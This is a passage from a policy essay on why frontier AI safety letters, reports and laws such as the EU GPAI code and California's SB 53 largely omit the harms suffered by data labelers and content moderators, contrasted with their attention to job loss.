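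The latest letters are narrower and more specific. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. The statement's preamble lists "human economic obsolescence" among the concerns. In July 2026 staff of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Their letter, reprinted in full in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is only a few paragraphs long and concerns the speed of automated AI research. Two months earlier, unions and other groups had written to Congress about AI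 at work (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026).

| Document | Data workers | Job loss | Employers' use of AI on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | No | No |
| Open letter on the summit, October 2023 | No | Only that AI squeezes out artists and small businesses | Yes |
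| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | No | Only "employment" in a list of areas where AI is in use |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Yes, including trauma | Yes, a full section | No section on it |
| EU code, safety chapter, 2025 | Annotators, as a source of bias in tests | "Economic security" among examples of risks | Not among its listed risks |
| SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk, 2025 | No | No | No |
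| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No | Yes, in the preamble | No |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Yes, as an input to training | Yes, a full section | No section on it |
| Letter to Congress, May 2026 | No | As a threat to workers' economic stability | Yes |
| Laboratory staff's letter, July 2026 | No | No | No |

Job loss appears more often than data labor, probably because it affects far more people, including the voters and professionals for whom these documents are written. Job loss also results from what AI can do, whereas the harm to labelers comes from how companies make it.

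### How the International AI Safety Report treated data workers

The fullest account of data labor in the frontier-risk documents is one paragraph in the 2025 report. An earlier version of that paragraph appeared in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The interim report used the term "ghost work" for labor that consumers seldom notice, such as moderating content and labeling data, and linked its growth to the demand for human feedback. It warned that graphic content, erratic schedules and heavy workloads could harm marginalized workers.

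The full International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, adds that exposure to graphic content can lead to PTSD and other mental trauma, that platforms move from country to country in search of cheaper labor, and that the work can give people in poorer countries opportunities. This summary is fair and includes most of the harm-shifting argument, but it groups human feedback with content moderation and classifier labeling, even though the evidence of trauma is much stronger for the latter two.

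The paragraph is in a section on why AI research is concentrated in rich countries. That section's key points cover computing power, training and infrastructure. They include poorer countries' lack of data centers but don't mention that workers in those countries had become ill. The section's closing discussion of challenges for policymakers doesn't mention labelers' conditions either. Job loss, by contrast, has about nine pages to itself.

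In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to what they call emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and the new edition has no section on the concentration of research. In explaining how developers build a model, they write that data workers help to collect and clean training data, and that labeling takes large amounts of human labor. They conclude that this stage is sensitive to changes in labor costs and to rules on cross-border contracts. A law that raised labelers' wages would therefore count as a cost to developers, and they do not suggest that it might also prevent harm.

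The change between the two editions is useful evidence about why data workers are missing from so many of these documents, because much else stayed the same. Bengio chaired both reports, and Kenya and the Philippines nominated experts for both. Nelson, who had criticized the technical safety agenda as too narrow, was a senior adviser on both, and Kasirzadeh, who studied the divide between ethics and safety papers, joined the writing group for the second. The decision about scope therefore explains the change better than a lack of people who knew about present harms. The writers had a respectable reason for that decision, since a new United Nations panel was due to cover AI's broader effects.

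But scope alone doesn't explain why job loss was kept. The likely reason is that job loss should grow as models become more capable, while a description of torture is just as hard for a data worker to read whether the label is used to train a weak model or a strong one.

### Why labelers' injuries do not meet the legal tests

European and Californian rules make a similar distinction. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes systemic risks as "risks from the most advanced models". Under its safety chapter, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Developers must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

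Developers must also consider other risks, with examples ranging from public mental health and economic security to the welfare of nonhuman beings. A developer could in principle add harm to its labelers' mental health, but that harm would still fail the requirement about capabilities, because labeling data for a simple spam filter can cause it too.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of several things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

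The team that labeled text for OpenAI had between 36 and 51 members. If all 51 had been seriously injured, they would have just passed California's threshold of 50, and the more than 140 Facebook moderators with diagnoses are almost three times that number. Neither group would count under the law, even if the threshold were 5, because their injuries built up over months and no model had attacked anything or evaded control. Critics who think frontier rules ignore labelers because there are too few of them are therefore only partly right, since the rules exclude this kind of harm however many people are hurt.

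#### Two European provisions that come close

Developers who sign the European code agree to report serious incidents. If a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, they must tell the authorities within 15 days of learning of the connection. The wording leaves unclear whether this covers a red teamer who developed PTSD from a chatbot's replies. The developer could argue that the chatbot only produced what the red teamer asked for, so the test went as planned and there was no incident. The rule would rarely help someone who labels text from the web, because usually no model from that developer wrote the text.

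The code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as a developer not retaliating against "any person" who learns information about systemic risks through work for the developer and gives it to the authorities. This could plausibly include a red teamer employed by a contractor. It would cover her for reporting that a model had explained how to make a nerve agent, but not for reporting that the contractor had canceled her counseling.

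Labor campaigners and safety campaigners both have reason to oppose strict confidentiality agreements. The Data Labelers Association in Kenya opposes them, and they could also discourage data workers from warning anyone about a dangerous model. People who test models all day are among the first to see how those models fail.

### Who took part

Unions partly blamed the guest list for the content of the Bletchley summit. According to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, the prime minister's representative had said that only 100 people could attend because the venue was small. Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions and wider civil society were denied proper representation. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the discussion as "broad and inclusive".

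The 2023 AI Safety Summit drew a fairly broad range of countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, India and the Philippines, which all supply data labor. But a government does not necessarily speak for its data workers, and may prefer to avoid a subject that could discourage foreign clients. The session on safety testing on the second day had a much narrower group of participants. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies, ten countries and the European Union. The list includes OpenAI and Meta, which had both bought labor from Sama, but none of the four countries above.

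Even so, the guest list can't be the main explanation, because the people outside the summit also left data workers out. The organizations behind the open letter, which included the International Trade Union Confederation and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, could name any harm they liked. They chose firing by algorithm, unfair loan decisions, police surveillance and the power of large technology companies, although the TIME investigation had been published nine months earlier. The labor example in another statement about the summit, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, was also algorithmic management, which affects workers' "pay, wellbeing, and autonomy".

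This omission is understandable, because a union normally speaks for its members. Most members of British and American unions work for employers who might use AI on them, and very few label data. In October 2023 the data workers in Nairobi were only beginning to organize. Still, data workers were missing from both the safety camp's documents and those of the labor movement in rich countries.

The July 2026 letter excluded data workers in a different way, because its signatories were employees of AI companies. According to a count that thezvi reproduced, they included 546 people at Anthropic (9.8 percent of its staff) and 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent). Labelers usually work for contractors or as freelancers, so they fall outside this group, however much they contribute to the models. Their signatures probably would not have changed the text. The letter kept to one request that people with very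 different views could support and left out almost everything else, including any explicit mention of extinction.

### The Future of Life Institute and the unions

In May 2026, 40 organizations asked Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group focused on low- and middle-income workers, led the effort with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other organizations. The 40 organizations warned that employers' use of AI could threaten workers' rights, privacy and livelihoods and expose them to discrimination. They wanted federal law to set a minimum and let states go further. They also condemned a December 2025 executive order meant to block state AI laws.

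The Future of Life Institute and the charity Oxfam America signed the letter after it had gone to Congress. The institute, which had called for a pause to prevent loss of control, joined a list that included unions of teachers, domestic workers and screenwriters. Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, had also signed. The institute's *Open Letters* includes an earlier letter, from October 2023, that it wrote with Encode (then called Encode Justice), asking for three American policies to address both current and future harms.

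Unions and safety groups seem to have allied against a common opponent. Unions want states to be able to restrict workplace surveillance, and safety groups want them to be able to pass laws like SB 53. Both would lose if the federal government overrode state laws. Such an alliance can be sincere and useful even if the partners disagree about which risks matter most. It is also some evidence against the distraction argument. But signing a letter takes little effort, and because the institute joined late, it probably had no part in choosing the letter's subjects.

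The letter does not show that the safety camp has taken up the complaint about data labor. It concerns workers "across the country", which excludes data workers in Nairobi and Manila. It would help American contractors who rate chatbot answers if their employers used AI to monitor or dismiss them, but it does not address what they have to read or whether the company that buys their ratings owes them anything.

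Some researchers want labor to have a larger place in safety research itself. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) criticizes the way rich countries and their companies set the terms on which poorer countries get AI, and borrows the term "data colonialism" for it. The paper says poorer countries remain consumers of AI innovations rather than producers. This is a reasonable description of who owns the models and data centers, but not of who does the work, since people in Kenya and the Philippines have produced many of the labels.

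### What developers disclose

Some of the documents that developers publish about their own models now discuss labor. Anthropic releases a system card with each major model, a long report on tests of what the model can do and how dangerous it might be. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has a short passage on the crowd workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. In it, Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe working practices and follow its standards for workers' wellness, wherever the workers live.

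This passage matters because it includes the people who do safety work in the safety record, in the same document as the tests for weapons knowledge and loss of control. But it doesn't give wages, the number of workers or any limit on exposure, and it doesn't report whether anyone checked that the platforms complied. OpenAI's 2022 assurances about its vendors had the same weakness.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index sets a more detailed standard for disclosure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities first published it in October 2023, scoring ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Several questions covered data labor, including where workers lived, what they earned and what protections they had. The developers received 17 percent of the available points for labor, compared with an average of 37 percent for the whole index.

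The index measures only disclosure. A company that published a wage of $1.32 an hour would score higher than one that paid $20 and kept it secret. The low score still means that outsiders could not check most developers' claims about fair pay. Rishi Bommasani, who led the index, also helped write both editions of the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition discusses poor transparency about training data, models and tests, which could be a starting point for connecting data labor to frontier risk. If a company will not disclose who judged its model's answers and under what conditions, outsiders have less reason to trust the judgments.

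### What data workers ask for

Data workers' own organizations have focused on their members' jobs. At a large meeting of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi in early 2026, 404 Media heard a speaker named Angela compare today's technology companies to the imperial company that once ran the region for Britain. She said labelers were at "the bottom of the bottom" of the supply chain. She urged them to fight for the environment as well as for labor rights, and named Apple, Meta and Google's Gemini among their opponents.

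The association's broader concern is thus the power of foreign companies, an issue much closer to the ethics camp's concerns than to the safety camp's.

In May 2024, ninety-seven data workers and moderators in Kenya wrote an open letter to President Biden while Kenya's president, William Ruto, was visiting Washington and the two countries were negotiating over trade. They had worked on projects for companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Scale AI. They described their conditions as modern slavery and asked Biden to make sure that American technology companies obeyed labor law abroad and stopped breaking up unions. They wrote that they had watched or read about beheadings and child abuse for less than $2 an hour. They did not mention the danger that advanced AI might escape human control.

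Someone campaigning for a therapist and a written contract has no particular reason to take a position on superintelligence, and doing so might divide the members, so we can't infer from these demands that data workers dismiss frontier risk. Developers and governments could satisfy nearly all of the demands without settling any part of the dispute between the camps.

### Whether labor law is the better place

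Some people who accept that labelers have been mistreated may still want the subject kept out of frontier-risk rules. Most of the workers' demands concern wages, contracts and injuries at work, which labor inspectors and courts already deal with. The European code follows this division, since its drafters describe it as part of a larger body of EU law. The drafters also had practical reasons to keep it short. In a statement published with the code, their chairs complained that the EU's AI Office needed many more expert staff and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people. An office already struggling to hire people who can test for bioweapons knowledge would have difficulty also inspecting the counseling offered to workers in Nairobi.

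This is a good argument for leaving most enforcement to labor authorities, but labor law works best when the worker, the employer and the company that profits are in one country. A Kenyan court can order a contractor to pay damages, but the contractor may have little money, and the client that set the price and the deadline is in California. Freelancers on a platform may have no legal employer anywhere.

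Frontier rules already apply directly to the client, the AI developer. Under the European code, developers send the AI Office a report on each model describing how they tested it and what resources their testers had. With a few more lines, these reports could also include the testers' pay and the record of exposure and consent that *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* proposes for model cards. This would add very little work for the AI Office, because it would not have to inspect anything itself. But it would address only part of the problem, since much labeling is unrelated to testing for systemic risk.

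Supply chain laws could go further, because they make large buyers responsible for abuses at their suppliers, whatever the product. The EU adopted one in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, but lawmakers have since delayed it and limited it to the largest companies. Such a law treats a data labeler's nightmares much as it treats a garment worker's lung damage, and doesn't require anyone to show a connection to frontier AI.
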